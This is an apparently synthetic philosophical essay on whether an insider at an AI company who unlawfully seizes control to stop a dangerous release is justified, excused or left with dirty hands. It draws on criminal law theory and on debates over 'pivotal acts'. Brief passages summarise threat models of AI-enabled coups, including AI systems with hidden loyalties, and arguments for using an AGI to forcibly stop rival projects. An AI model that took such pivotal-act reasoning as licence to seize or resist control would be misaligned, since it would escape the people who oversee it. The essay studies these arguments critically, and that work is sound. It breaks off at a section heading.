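# Justification, excuse and dirty hands: judging someone who does wrong to avert an AI catastrophe

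## What justification, excuse and moral remainder mean

Justifying an act means arguing that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. Excusing it means admitting that it was wrong but arguing that the person who did it deserves less blame, or none. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long sorted defences this way, mostly for familiar cases such as a driver who speeds to a hospital or a clerk who opens a safe at gunpoint. People who worry about advanced AI have started to argue over a case that raises the same distinction. An insider at an AI company believes that a system the company is about to release will cause a catastrophe. Without lawful authority, the insider takes control and stops the release, shutting out colleagues and public authorities. The questions are whether this was right and, if it was wrong, whether the insider deserves blame and whether a court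 should punish them.

How the insider does it has no bearing on those questions. What was true, what the insider had reason to believe and what the insider wanted all do, so it helps to fix four versions of the seizure, as the unlawful taking of control will be called:

- **Version A:** the danger is real, and nothing short of the seizure would have averted it.
- **Version B:** there is no danger, but the insider's belief in it was reasonable on the evidence.
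- **Version C:** there is no danger, and the insider's belief in it was careless.
- **Version D:** the danger is real, as in version A, but the insider acted because they wanted power.

On the day, colleagues could hardly tell these versions apart. Even in version A the catastrophe never arrives, because the insider stopped it, and everyone else sees a person who has taken something that was not theirs and claims to have had a good reason. The insider in version D will make the same claim.

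### Why people discuss the case

Part of the interest in this question comes from the idea of a "pivotal act" in AI safety writing. Most people who use the phrase mean a single drastic act that would prevent everyone else from building catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defined it more broadly. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes his definition, which covers actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and complains that people pick the term up from context and stretch it. A commenter on the post wanted to drop the term because it nudges people towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity may need to change course but argues for doing so through many people and institutions, which takes more coordination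 than one decisive act but may require less extreme risk-taking.

The insider's seizure resembles a pivotal act on a smaller scale. It stops one release at one company, while other companies carry on. To defend it as having saved the world, one would have to suppose either that the danger lay in this one system or that the insider went on to take more control and keep it for longer. Version A avoids this problem by stipulation, which a real insider could not do.

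The other source of interest is fear of such people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. The researchers think the likeliest culprits are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They say the risk would rise with AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities. All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote. They call such a takeover "wholly illegitimate" and worry that whoever carried it out might hold power indefinitely. Their remedies include audits, government oversight, and sharing capabilities among several independent parties.

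Stopping a release is very different from toppling a government, but the same people can be involved in both. The safeguards Forethought recommends to protect against the insider in version D would also obstruct the insider in version A. Anyone who argues that version A is right has to consider how the insider in version D will use that argument.

### Austin's distinction

The usual starting point for separating justification from excuse is a lecture by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Austin imagines someone accused of doing something bad, wrong, inept or unwelcome. The accused, or a friend, might justify the act by admitting that he did it and arguing that it was good, right, sensible or permissible, either in general or on that occasion. Or he might offer an excuse, conceding that it was not a good thing to have done but protesting that it is unfair to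 say simply that he did it. Perhaps somebody nudged him, it was partly an accident, he did it only incidentally while doing something else, or he saw the situation quite differently. People who justify themselves, in Austin's phrase, "accept responsibility but deny that it was bad", while people who excuse themselves admit that it was bad but accept less than full responsibility, or none.

Austin's most ordinary example is a dropped tea-tray, where "an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. He thought the two defences were distinct in principle, but that people use the words loosely and that some pleas fall between the two. A man who pleads provocation may mean that the other party roused such a violent impulse in him that he was not acting fully of his own accord, which is an excuse, or that he was entitled to hit back after such an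 injury, which is a justification. Austin also says that the average excuse gets us only "out of the fire into the frying pan", meaning that it usually doesn't clear a person.

The insider in version A will admit taking control and justify it as the right thing to do. In version B, once the facts are known, the natural plea is "I was looking at it quite differently", though lawyers disagree over whether a reasonable mistake excuses an act or justifies it. Austin's description of excuses as ways of disowning an act in whole or part fits this insider a little awkwardly, because they planned the seizure, meant it and would stand by the reasoning.

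In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner separates excuses from denials of responsibility. Someone who hits another person and says "I finally lost my temper" is offering an excuse, since he presents the blow as a wrong but understandable human reaction. Someone who says a new medicine left him unaware of what he was doing is denying responsibility, and a person who was not responsible needs no excuse. Gardner points out that someone who kills an abusive partner may prefer to plead provocation even where mental illness would be the easier route to acquittal, because people want others to judge them as reasonable beings. The insider would surely want that too. On this view, a person who offers an excuse admits the wrong and contests the blame.

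### Wrong, blameworthy, punishable

People arguing about cases like this tend to mix up three questions: whether the act was wrong, whether the agent is to blame for it (in legal terms, culpable), and whether anyone should punish the agent.

Criminal lawyers consider justification before excuse. In an encyclopedia article, *Justification*, the legal theorist George Fletcher says a court asks whether the suspect broke a valid prohibition, then whether the breach was unjustified, then whether the suspect is personally accountable for it, and stops if any answer is "no". Killing a fly breaks no prohibition, so it needs no defence. Killing an attacker in self-defence breaks the prohibition on killing people, but it is justified and therefore lawful. When an insane person kills an innocent one, the killing is wrong, but the killer is not accountable for it. The seizure breaks a prohibition in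 all four versions, so the argument about the insider begins with whether the breach was justified.

Punishment is a separate question from blame because a person can deserve blame without being punished, or be punished without deserving blame. A diplomat may be to blame for doing wrong but go unpunished because diplomatic immunity bars a trial. Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that such immunity does not exculpate anyone, and she also distinguishes excusing from pardoning and forgiving. A president could pardon the careless insider of version C without supposing that the insider was blameless.

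Conversely, a court might convict someone whom nobody blames. In a companion article, *Excuse*, Fletcher describes a utilitarian argument for doing so: if courts ignore good excuses, people will hold themselves to a higher standard, and the gains to the many may outweigh the harm to the few whom the courts punish. In version B, for example, the insider made a mistake that any careful person would have made, but a judge might still want to convict so that the next insider checks again. Fletcher replies that a court owes justice to the person in front of it. He cites Lord Morris, who wrote in a 1975 House of Lords duress case that a law ignoring the plight of a person under mortal threat would be "censorious and inhumane".

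A plea that fails to prevent conviction can still be a reason for a lighter sentence. Gardner observes that a court either convicts or does not, whereas punishment comes in degrees, and that judges have far more freedom in what they consider at sentencing than in what they accept as a defence.

### What other people may do

Justified and excused insiders both escape blame, but Fletcher argues that the difference between them affects more than their honour, because it determines what everyone else may do about the act.

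Whether an act is justified or merely excused affects the position of anyone who helps. Fletcher holds that justifications are universal, so if a victim may fight off an attacker, a bystander who sees what is going on may do so too. Excuses are personal, since they rest on the pressure on one particular person. German law extends the excuse of duress to people who act to protect relatives or others close to them, but on the usual view someone who steps in for strangers has chosen freely and has no such excuse. If the seizure in version A is justified, a colleague who knows the facts may join in. If it is merely excused, the colleague needs an excuse of their own. Joshua Dressler's criminal law treatise, in the section *Justification versus Excuse*, describes a case in which a man kills under an insane delusion with a gun that a sane friend handed him. The killer may go free, but a court can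 still convict the friend of murder.

Chin (2009), in *Unjustified*, doubts that courts need the distinction for this purpose. Under modern codes, he says, a helper's liability depends on her own conduct and state of mind, so someone who reasonably believed she was assisting something lawful should not be condemned because the man she assisted turned out to be a criminal. If he is right, the colleague's liability depends on what the colleague thought, and it hardly matters whether the insider's act is classified as justified or excused.

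Whether an act is justified or only excused also affects whether others may resist it. Fletcher's example is a prisoner who breaks out to escape threatened violence, and whose guards know his reason. Guards may use reasonable force against unlawful challenges to the order of the prison, so they may stop him if his escape is only excused, but not if it is justified and therefore lawful. Similarly, nobody may claim self-defence against a police officer who uses necessary force in a valid arrest, which is justified, but anyone may fight off an insane assailant, who is only excused. Fletcher concludes that if guards have a right, even a duty, to stop prisoners escaping from dire conditions, as most people think, then those conditions can only excuse the escape.

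The insider's colleagues and the police will try to take back the company's systems. If the seizure in version A is justified, Fletcher's view implies that their attempt is wrongful, even if they have lawful orders. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to class even version A as excused rather than justified. A defender of the insider could instead deny that a justified act takes away everyone else's right to resist it. The police officer has not seen the insider's evidence and has good reason to distrust people who seize things and promise to explain later, so perhaps both act rightly. But a justification that leaves others free to resist is much weaker than the one Fletcher describes, and the defender should say which kind they mean.

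Justification and excuse also differ in whether others should imitate the act. Chin quotes a representative definition by the criminal law scholar Paul Robinson, on which society should encourage or at least tolerate justified conduct when similar circumstances recur, while people should avoid excused conduct even in the same situation. Fletcher explains this by saying that justifications rest on norms addressed to the public, which create exceptions to the criminal law's prohibitions, while excuses rest on norms addressed to judges and juries, which leave the prohibitions unchanged. A defendant whom a court excuses for not knowing the law would be guilty if he left the courthouse and did the same thing again. Someone who breaks the law expecting to be excused has a weaker claim to an excuse as a result.

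A public rule that permits the seizure in version A will also cover everyone who believes they are in version A, including the insiders in versions B and C. Fletcher sees a similar danger in letting private citizens weigh costs and benefits. He asks why a citizen may not blow up the Alaska pipeline if some judges think it threatens more harm than its destruction would do. His answer is that the law confines such pleas to imminent dangers so that individual calculations do not displace the legislature's. An insider can plead urgency when facing a release tomorrow, but not when fearing the company's general direction.

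### The law's verdict and morality's

All this assumes that "justified" means the same thing in law as in ethics, which Berman (2003) disputes in *Justification and Excuse, Law and Morality*. Most theorists, he says, tie the legal categories to moral ones, so that a justified defendant did nothing morally wrongful and an excused defendant did wrong without being morally blameworthy. Berman instead defines the categories without moral judgment, using the difference between rules for how the public should behave and rules for how officials should respond. In criminal law, a justified act is not a crime, while an excused defendant has committed a crime but is not punishable for it.

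The legal and moral verdicts can therefore differ. Legislators might decide that no private seizure of an AI system is ever lawful, because courts could not check the insider's story or because a narrow exception would attract too many people. The insider in version A would then be a criminal who may have done the right thing morally. If legislators instead wrote an exception that covered honest and reasonable errors, version B would involve no crime, even though the staff lost control of their company for nothing. Berman argues that such choices are matters of policy, which depend on fairness, efficiency and what courts can manage, and that analysing the concept of justification cannot settle them.

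Chin goes further and doubts that the legal distinction between justification and excuse serves any purpose. A complete defence of either kind ends a prosecution. An acquittal also doesn't show that the defendant acted well, since a jury that strongly suspects murder must acquit if the proof falls just short. And jurors who tried to apply the theorists' definitions would sometimes have to decide what would have happened, such as whether a supposed arsonist, shot as he reached for the match, really planned to start a fire. In the insider's case, they would have to decide what a system would have done had the company released it. They might never be able to tell version A from version B.

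These doubts are about courts, not the moral question. Gardner thinks the classification matters mainly for moral reasons anyway, because judges need to understand and explain why something counts as a defence if they are to treat the people before them properly.

### Moral remainder and dirty hands

Austin's distinction between justification and excuse also doesn't cover people who did the right thing but may not feel, or be, entirely free of guilt or obligation. Moral remainder is the guilt, regret, or debt to the people harmed that is left after someone chooses rightly between conflicting duties. Someone has dirty hands when they do what is right, all things considered, and are still guilty of a moral wrong in doing it.

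The milder idea appears even in criminal law. Fletcher remarks that a justified killing leaves "a sense of regret" that a human being has died, and he uses this to distinguish justified breaches from acts that break no prohibition. A surgeon who operates with the patient's consent has nothing of the kind to regret. In his notes to *The Problem of Dirty Hands* (2018), C. A. J. Coady credits the philosopher W. D. Ross with the thought that a person who rightly sets one duty aside may have a further duty to make up for it "somehow". Even if the insider in version A acted rightly, the colleagues they shut out had done nothing to deserve it, and might reasonably expect at least an explanation and an apology.

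Dirty hands is a stronger claim, because it adds guilt. Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, contrasts its advocates, who say that averting a catastrophe may require doing evil, with consequentialists so taken with the prospect of a better world that they decline to call the means evil. Michael Walzer, quoted in Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, says the politician who does such evil "will feel guilty", and holds that he ought to. Criminal theory has a loose counterpart in Morawetz's *Reconstructing the Criminal Defenses* (1986), which proposed a category of "justified wrongs" alongside justifications and excuses. In Austin's terms the phrase is close to a contradiction, since to justify an act is to deny that it was bad. An insider who said "I had to do it, and I wronged you" would be asking their colleagues to accept both that the act was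 necessary and that it wronged them.

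## The view that averting catastrophe makes the act right

On one view, the insider in version A needs nobody's forgiveness. Taking control was right because it did little harm compared with what it prevented, and people are not guilty of doing what is right. The insider may still feel dreadful afterwards. Those who hold this view think the feeling can be useful, or at least understandable, but that the insider doesn't deserve it.

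### Whether every option can be wrong

The philosopher Thomas Nagel worried, in *War and Massacre* (1972), that someone who can avert a disaster only by breaking an important moral principle may do wrong whatever they choose. Michael Walzer describes two replies in *Political Action* (1973). One came from R. B. Brandt, who thought this could not happen because guidelines and calculations always show either that one option is right or that it does not matter which we take.

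In version A, the release causes a catastrophe if the insider does nothing. If the insider takes control, colleagues lose access to their work, the company loses money and the insider breaks the law. Brandt's approach counts those harms in full, but because preventing the catastrophe outweighs them, it does not call the act wrong.

The other reply came from R. M. Hare, who tried to explain why people who have done right so often feel that they have done wrong. Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, separated the general principles that we should teach because they form good characters from the more specific ones that help with particular cases. He develops the idea in a later lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (1978). General principles such as "keep your promises" and "don't lie" have to be fairly simple, because people must learn them and apply them in new situations. Hare compares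 a person without the habit of following them to a driver who has to work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the brake.

Simple principles sometimes conflict, and our feelings about them can't settle the conflict, because those feelings come from the same upbringing as the principles. Hare's remedy, which he calls critical thinking, is to consider the situation in as much detail as needed and look for a judgment you could accept for every situation exactly like it, including those in which you are one of the other people involved. He thinks only judgments that do the best, all in all, for everybody pass this test. Critical thinking therefore gives the same answers as act-utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

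An insider who tries this in version A has to imagine being one of the colleagues the seizure shuts out. That colleague loses a lot, but would probably have been a victim of the catastrophe too. Most of the people the seizure harms are better off overall because of it.

Hare discusses a much worse case, from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a small warship can destroy an enemy submarine only by dropping depth charges among shipwrecked survivors, who will die. If he holds back, the submarine will go on to sink more ships. He drops them in anguish, and Hare believes we would think less of him if he felt none. Hare makes the same point about lying. If he were smuggling a woman out through the Berlin Wall in his luggage, he would feel guilty about lying to the guards even though he was quite sure that he ought to lie. The guilt comes from the training that keeps him honest the rest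 of the time, and he would be a worse man without it, but it does not show that he should have told the truth.

Hare dismisses the idea that both options might be wrong. He asks why wrongness would bother anybody if it were just a property that every available act happened to have. He thinks people in these situations suffer because they are trying to find out what they ought to do and can't work it out from their principles. He compares them to rats in a maze with no exit, and believes they should give up the theory that put them there.

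Hare's theory helps the insider less than it first appears to. He warns that people under stress and short of time easily "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves, and he thinks firm moral habits exist partly to prevent this. An insider who has to act before tomorrow's release is stressed, short of time, and stands to gain a lot of power. Hare's approach therefore allows that the seizure in version A is right and that a well-brought-up person in the insider's position would still be very reluctant to trust the reasoning that leads to it.

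### Nielsen's lesser evil

Kai Nielsen reaches the same conclusion without relying on utilitarianism in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), so someone who rejects utilitarianism could still accept it. He is responding to Walzer, who imagines a political leader authorising the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are about to go off. Walzer thinks that the leader should give the order and that he commits a moral crime by doing so. According to Primoratz's summary in *Politics and Morality* (2007), Nielsen replies that this is "paradox-mongering". Nielsen argues that torture is normally a moral crime, but the leader has to choose between two grave evils, and the right thing to do is choose the lesser.

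Part of the objection, as Eggert (2025) reports it, is that an act can be right in one context and wrong in another, but nothing can be both right and wrong without qualification. If "wrong" means "what you ought not to do, all things considered", and the insider ought to take control, all things considered, then taking control isn't wrong. Critics of Nielsen have to say that "wrong" can mean something else, for instance that the act wrongs a particular person. Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Nielsen's harsher description of dirty hands as "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues".

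Nielsen defends what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that we can't specify in advance any kind of act for which consequences never matter. A person can accept this and still believe that promises, rights and loyalty matter for their own sake, so long as none of them is absolute. He concedes that it is often difficult to establish that a terrible act will lead to less evil, but he thinks that once someone has established it, refusing to act is a way of evading morality. According to the Stanford entry, he also distinguishes feeling guilty from being guilty. A decent insider will feel guilty for having deceived and shut out people who trusted them, just as many people feel guilty for surviving an accident, but the feeling doesn't settle whether they did anything wrong.

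Garcia Gibson defends a similar view of politics in *Two views on political lesser evil* (2018). He considers Alan Gewirth's argument that if someone else will knowingly or recklessly cause a disaster, they are responsible for it, not the person who could have prevented it. An insider might find this a relief, because the people who approve the release would be to blame for whatever followed. Garcia Gibson replies with the example of a driver who is about to run down a man who can neither see nor hear her coming. A bystander who could easily push the man out of the way ought to do so, even though the driver would be the one who killed him.

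It is harder to say whether the insider *must* act. Garcia Gibson accepts two reasons from Thomas Hill why ordinary people need not always do the lesser evil. We need to know roughly what our responsibilities are in order to build a life around them, and we could not have friends if every promise came with the condition "unless I find that breaking it would prevent something worse". He thinks politicians give up these protections when they take office. An engineer has not given them up, and the colleagues in our case trusted the insider as a colleague. So even a strong defender of the lesser evil might conclude that the insider in version A may take control but doesn't have to. Garcia Gibson also declines to defend breaking the law. When a referee objected that politicians in constitutional democracies have a strict duty to obey it, he replied only that plenty of lesser evils are legal, such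 as lying in negotiations. That reply doesn't cover the seizure, which is illegal.

### Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code

American criminal law has a defence with much the same structure. It is in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state laws. Thomas Morawetz explains it in the part on necessity in the encyclopedia's *Justification*.

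First, the defendant must have believed that the act was necessary to avoid an evil to themselves or someone else. Morawetz takes this to mean that the act must be the least harmful option available, so an insider who knows that a regulator could stop the release in time has no defence. The belief may be mistaken. A passer-by who sees a rehearsal of *Julius Caesar*, thinks the stabbing is real and tackles the actor playing Brutus can still plead necessity. On this condition, then, the insider in version B is in the same position as the one in version A, although not every lawyer would call a reasonable mistake a justification.

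Second, the evil avoided must be greater than the evil the broken law exists to prevent, and the defendant's own values don't count in that comparison. Morawetz's example is the captain of a sinking ship who saves a valuable cargo of paintings and lets the passengers drown. In version A this element is easy to satisfy, since the laws against the seizure protect things like property and the company's right to run its own affairs.

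Third, the defence is unavailable if the Code or the law defining the offence already contains an exception or defence for the situation. If a statute let employees override a dangerous system only after alerting a named official, an insider who skipped that step could not fall back on the general defence. The defence is also unavailable if it plainly appears that the legislature meant to rule it out. Morawetz adds that courts generally refuse the defence when the weighing of harms depends on a political or moral controversy. A government that goes to war has already decided that staying out would be worse, and a protester cannot use a criminal trial to reopen the question.

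Under the last element, defendants lose the defence if they recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency or misjudged the need to act, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. This is generous to the insider of version C, whose carelessness about the danger doesn't remove the defence if the charge requires proof of acting on purpose.

The Code does not require the danger to be imminent, so an insider could act against one that was still months away, provided that acting now was necessary. New York's statute, which is based on the Code, does require imminence. The act must be an emergency measure against an injury that is about to occur, through no fault of the defendant, and the harm avoided must clearly outweigh the harm done by ordinary standards of intelligence and morality.

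The Code's drafters thought that choosing the lesser evil was the principle behind every justification, including self-defence and the use of force by police. Alan Brudner, whose criticism Morawetz reports, replies that we can explain the established defences by their overall reduction of harm without letting each person in a crisis weigh the harms for themselves. Hare has a similar worry about people who distort their reasoning to get the answer they want, but he relies on good character to prevent this, whereas Brudner would rely on the law.

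Even a jury that accepted all of this would not quite have found that the insider did the right thing. *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions* (Schopp, 1993) describes a dispute between Fletcher, who thinks that justifications should identify right conduct, and critics who think that they sometimes cover conduct that is only tolerable. The critics point out that a person may lawfully kill an attacker in their own home even when retreating was possible and morally better. A necessity acquittal implies more than that, because the jury must have accepted that the alternative was worse. But someone could still accept that the seizure was permissible and admire the colleague who refused to take part.

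### The pivotal-act argument

The people who defend pivotal acts, in the narrower sense of forcibly stopping everyone else's dangerous projects, make the lesser-evil argument on the largest possible scale. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who rejects it, says he has heard it from dozens of people. His post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) restates it in three steps:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
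2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one that kills everybody.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to stop the other projects by force.

Critch accepts the first step and, with a small change of wording, the second. He denies that the third follows, mainly because he thinks a company could show its evidence to outsiders and get their help. Some of the people he argued with were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. When he pressed them, they told him that shutting down other labs was "the only morally right thing for them to do", since otherwise nobody would do it.

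The comments on the post contain a more careful defence. One commenter says that people who discuss pivotal acts imagine a world like ours, in which they worry about extinction and most powerful institutions don't. Telling them to leave the job to the United Nations is useless if they can't get it to care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter writes, while agreeing that advocating aggressive unilateral action has costs. Another commenter thinks most proponents would admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but that they think regulation is even less likely to.

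Defenders and critics largely agree about how bad extinction would be but disagree about whether anything lawful would prevent it. A court would ask the insider the same question when considering a plea of necessity. The insider's claim that nothing else will work is narrower than that of someone defending a pivotal act, because it concerns one release at one company. In principle, someone could check it by going to the regulator, the board or the press first. The defender of a pivotal act has to predict how every government will behave over several years.

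### A worked example

Version A assumes certainty, but a real insider would have to act on probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *q* the chance that the seizure prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and *r* the chance that the seizure itself causes a comparable disaster, perhaps by putting a dangerous system in worse hands. The seizure then removes about *p × q* of risk and adds about *r*.

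All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%. The seizure removes 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is worth 8 million lives on average. Whether the seizure does more good than harm then depends on *r*:

| Chance that the seizure causes a disaster (*r*) | Expected lives lost through the seizure | Net effect in expected lives |
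|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 million saved |
| 0.05% | 4 million | 4 million saved |
| 0.1% | 8 million | none |
| 0.5% | 40 million | 32 million lost |

An insider who is sure about *p* and *q* still has to know whether the chance of making things worse is one in two thousand or one in two hundred, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Garcia Gibson says that an agent should normally adjust for probabilities and carry on, but he also lists biases that distort such estimates. People overrate what they can achieve, and they find an evil more necessary when committing it would benefit them. The first bias would raise the insider's estimate of *q*, and the second would raise the estimate of *p* and lower that of *r*. In a footnote, he accepts that people who have no idea of the probabilities should not do the certain evil at all, and most insiders may be in that position.

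An insider who forgets about *r* has the opposite problem, because the sum will come out in favor of almost anything. If *p* is one in ten thousand and *q* is one in a hundred, the chance that the seizure saves the world is one in a million, which is still worth 8,000 expected lives. No ordinary harm that the seizure might do to colleagues and shareholders comes near that. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously, including the careless insider, therefore meets the requirement that the evil avoided be greater than the evil done.

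Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the other legal elements, which are whether there is a lawful alternative, whether the danger is imminent, and whether the legislature has already made a contrary choice. None of these depends on the number of lives at stake. But they restrain the insider only if judges treat them as conditions the insider must meet, not as factors in the sum of consequences. Suppose that going to a regulator has a 9.9% chance of preventing the catastrophe and the seizure has a 10% chance, with *p* still at 1% and *r* at zero. A court would surely treat the regulator as a real alternative, but someone who merely adds up consequences would not, because the difference is worth 80,000 expected lives.

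A consequentialist can also support strict conditions, because a public that accepts pleas of necessity will hear many false ones. Garcia Gibson rejects an argument of this kind because nobody can count the false pleas and because the Allies might have lost the Second World War had their citizens held them to a rule against doing any evil. That is a good objection to a ban on all lesser evils. A rule against private seizures of AI systems would do far less harm, though it would still do some, since in some possible version A the law would require the insider to stand aside and let the catastrophe happen.

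### Whether the victims may still complain

The main objection to calling the seizure simply right is that the colleagues then seem to have no grounds for complaint. They lost their work and perhaps their reputations, and somebody they trusted deceived them. If the insider did nothing wrong, it is hard to see why the colleagues would be entitled to more than the sympathy we offer victims of bad luck.

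Terrance McConnell presses a stronger version of this, which Garcia Gibson discusses. Suppose that someone will torture two people unless you torture a third. If you refuse, the two may have a complaint against you, but the third would have a much stronger one if you agreed. McConnell concludes that violating a person's rights irreparably is always worse than letting someone else violate the rights of others. Garcia Gibson accepts his judgment about this case but not the general conclusion. He thinks that if refusing meant the torture of a great many people, their complaint would be stronger. He also denies that this makes rights worthless, because an irreparable violation is justified only if it prevents something *substantially* worse, and saving five lives would not justify taking one.

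This reply succeeds as a defence of the seizure, because the colleagues' losses are mostly reparable and there are billions of people on the other side. But it gives the colleagues very little protection, because a catastrophe on that scale outweighs any right they have. Calling one complaint stronger than another also implies that both exist, and the reply doesn't explain what happens to the weaker one after the insider has rightly acted against it.

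In a chapter that Primoratz summarises, Garrett Cullity argues that if I have to break a moral rule through no fault of my own, I can justify what I did to the people it harmed. I should regret it, but I have not wronged them and remorse would be out of place. If the predicament was my own fault, I cannot justify to them the actions that led to it, and I should feel remorse as well. The second case fits many insiders, because someone with enough access to stop a dangerous system may well have helped to build it. Their colleagues could then complain about their part in building it, even if they had no complaint about the seizure.

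Hare's account suggests a different reply. An insider with firm habits of honesty and loyalty will feel compunction about the colleagues and want to make it up to them. It is good for everyone that people are like this, so there are reasons to apologise and repair the damage even after acting rightly. Critics will answer that the colleagues want an apology because of what the insider did to them, not because apologising is a useful habit. Comparing outcomes, as the lesser-evil view does, can't settle whether a justified act can leave the insider owing them an apology for that reason, since both sides agree about which outcome was better.

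## The view that the act is wrong but can be excused

Someone who thinks the colleagues' complaint is sound can still decline to blame the insider. On this view the seizure wronged people and broke the law, and nobody should copy it, but the insider's position was so frightening that blaming them would be unfair. The colleagues get the admission they want, and the police may take the systems back, since Fletcher holds that people may resist an excused act. Whether the insider has an excuse depends on what counts as one, which theorists disagree about.

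### Having no real choice

Fletcher answers that an excused person acts involuntarily in a moral sense. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada drew on his work, as the law article *Necessity as a Justification* describes. The defendants were smugglers who had brought cannabis ashore because bad weather endangered their ship. The court compared such people to a lost climber, close to freezing, who breaks into a mountain cabin. He is physically able to stay outside and die, but nobody could reasonably ask that of him. *Self-Defence, Necessity, and Duress* quotes the court as saying of excuses like this that "the act was wrong but it is excused because it was unavoidable".

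Fletcher decides whether the climber's act was "unavoidable" partly by comparing the harms. If a man blew up a city to avoid a broken finger, we would say he had a choice, because we would expect him to accept the injury. So we have to decide how much a person should endure before we can tell whether he had a real choice. Benjamin Berger makes a related criticism in *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism*. He thinks that when Canadian judges talk about moral involuntariness, they treat people as mechanisms and so hide the moral judgment on which the criminal law depends.

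### Being unable to do better

Another theory excuses people who couldn't help what they did. Dressler's treatise describes its broadest form in the section *Underlying Theories of "Excuse"*: nobody is to blame for conduct caused by factors outside their control. A narrower version requires some breakdown in the person's own powers, such as an emotion so strong that it overwhelms their reason.

The journal article *Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) gives several reasons to think that this theory excuses too few people. Many people who give in to threats could have refused, although refusing would have been dangerous. If gangsters threaten the families of two people and one of them has the training to stay calm, it seems arbitrary to excuse only the one who panics. The theory also has trouble excluding people who shouldn't be excused. Someone who is certain of never being caught may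 find a temptation as hard to resist as a threat, but we don't excuse thieves because they were strongly tempted.

John Gardner raises a different objection in *The Gist of Excuses*. He imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. A motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is reaching for a gun, and he shoots her dead. A defender of the capacity theory would ask whether he was as level-headed as he was capable of being. Gardner doesn't see what this capacity could be beyond how level-headed the soldier actually was. Even if it existed, we could reply that a soldier in a dangerous place ought to have had more of it.

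### Living up to what we may expect

Gardner himself thinks that people with an excuse did wrong but lived up to the standards we are entitled to hold them to. Whether someone who gave in to a threat has an excuse depends on whether they showed as much courage as a person in that situation should have. It makes no difference that they have always been timid, or that most people are.

These standards vary with a person's role. A soldier should be more level-headed than most people, because coping with threats is his job, though we may expect less of a new recruit than of his sergeant. A mountaineer who cuts the rope to save himself is held to the standards of dependability that climbers rely on. Gardner adds that the law sometimes settles what a role requires, as it does with the integrity of company directors.

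The insider's role therefore counts for a lot. A person whose job is to study how AI systems might cause disasters should be harder to frighten than a passer-by who has just read about them, just as we expect surgeons to cope with blood. But we also want such a person to take the danger more seriously than everybody else. Safety research at AI companies is a much younger occupation than soldiering, and we have no long tradition to draw on in working out how these expectations fit together. Version C is easier, since carelessness with evidence is about the worst failing a safety researcher can have.

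The 2024 article agrees that excuses depend on what we may expect and sets out two standards. To decide whether an act is wrong, we weigh the reasons as an ordinary reasonable person would. Such a person is competent and in control of their emotions, counts everyone's interests equally and will make considerable sacrifices to do the right thing. To decide whether someone is to blame, we ask how much weight we could fairly and humanely expect that particular person to give those reasons, allowing for weaknesses and pressures that deserve sympathy. One such weakness, if we even want to call it that, is a parent's inability to be impartial about their own child.

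### Duress and necessity

The standard example of an excuse is duress, in which someone commits a crime because another person threatens to do something terrible otherwise. Lawyers used to classify a threat from a person as duress and a threat from nature as necessity. Milhizer (2004), in *Justification and Excuse*, shows that this rule works badly. Under it, someone who trespasses on a chemical plant to rescue a man from a toxic solvent would lose the necessity defence if a worker had released the solvent.

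It makes more sense to distinguish necessity from duress by whether the defendant must have prevented more harm than they caused. Necessity requires this when it is a justification, but duress doesn't. In Milhizer's example, a mother who trespasses in a hardware shop to get the tools to rescue her son from a burning house does the right thing. If a kidnapper orders her to rob the shop to get her son back, Milhizer classes her defence as an excuse, and he thinks it could succeed even if she had to do more harm than the kidnapper threatened.

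In the 2024 article's example, a gangster threatens to beat up the son of a hospital worker, Janice, unless she steals expensive medical equipment. The theft is likely to do substantially more harm than the beating. An impartial person would refuse, so the theft is wrong. English law would nonetheless acquit Janice if a "sober person of reasonable firmness" who shared her relevant characteristics would have done the same. For most of its history, however, English law has not accepted duress as a defence to murder.

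Sceptics ask why we need the second standard. If we sympathise with Janice so much that we refuse to punish her, we could say instead that stealing under a threat like this is permissible. The article concedes that this objection may be unanswerable in morality unless we commit to a particular theory of right and wrong. In criminal law there is an answer, because legislators have to care about things that individuals mostly don't. They need rules that are clear, that apply to everybody and that dishonest people can't exploit. Suppose a woman knows how to dispose of chemical waste safely without a permit. Legislators may have good reason to forbid it anyway, because less careful people would claim the same exception. She does wrong legally if she ignores the rule, but we might not blame her much for failing to think like a legislator.

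This argument could help the insider in version A. A ban on private seizures exists largely because of people like the insider in version D, and the insider in version A knows they are not like that. They might ask a court for some sympathy if they gave the ban less weight than a legislator would. But the argument works best for someone who has little to do with public rules, and we should expect a person with access to a system that could kill millions to care about how others might abuse such access.

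### The German code

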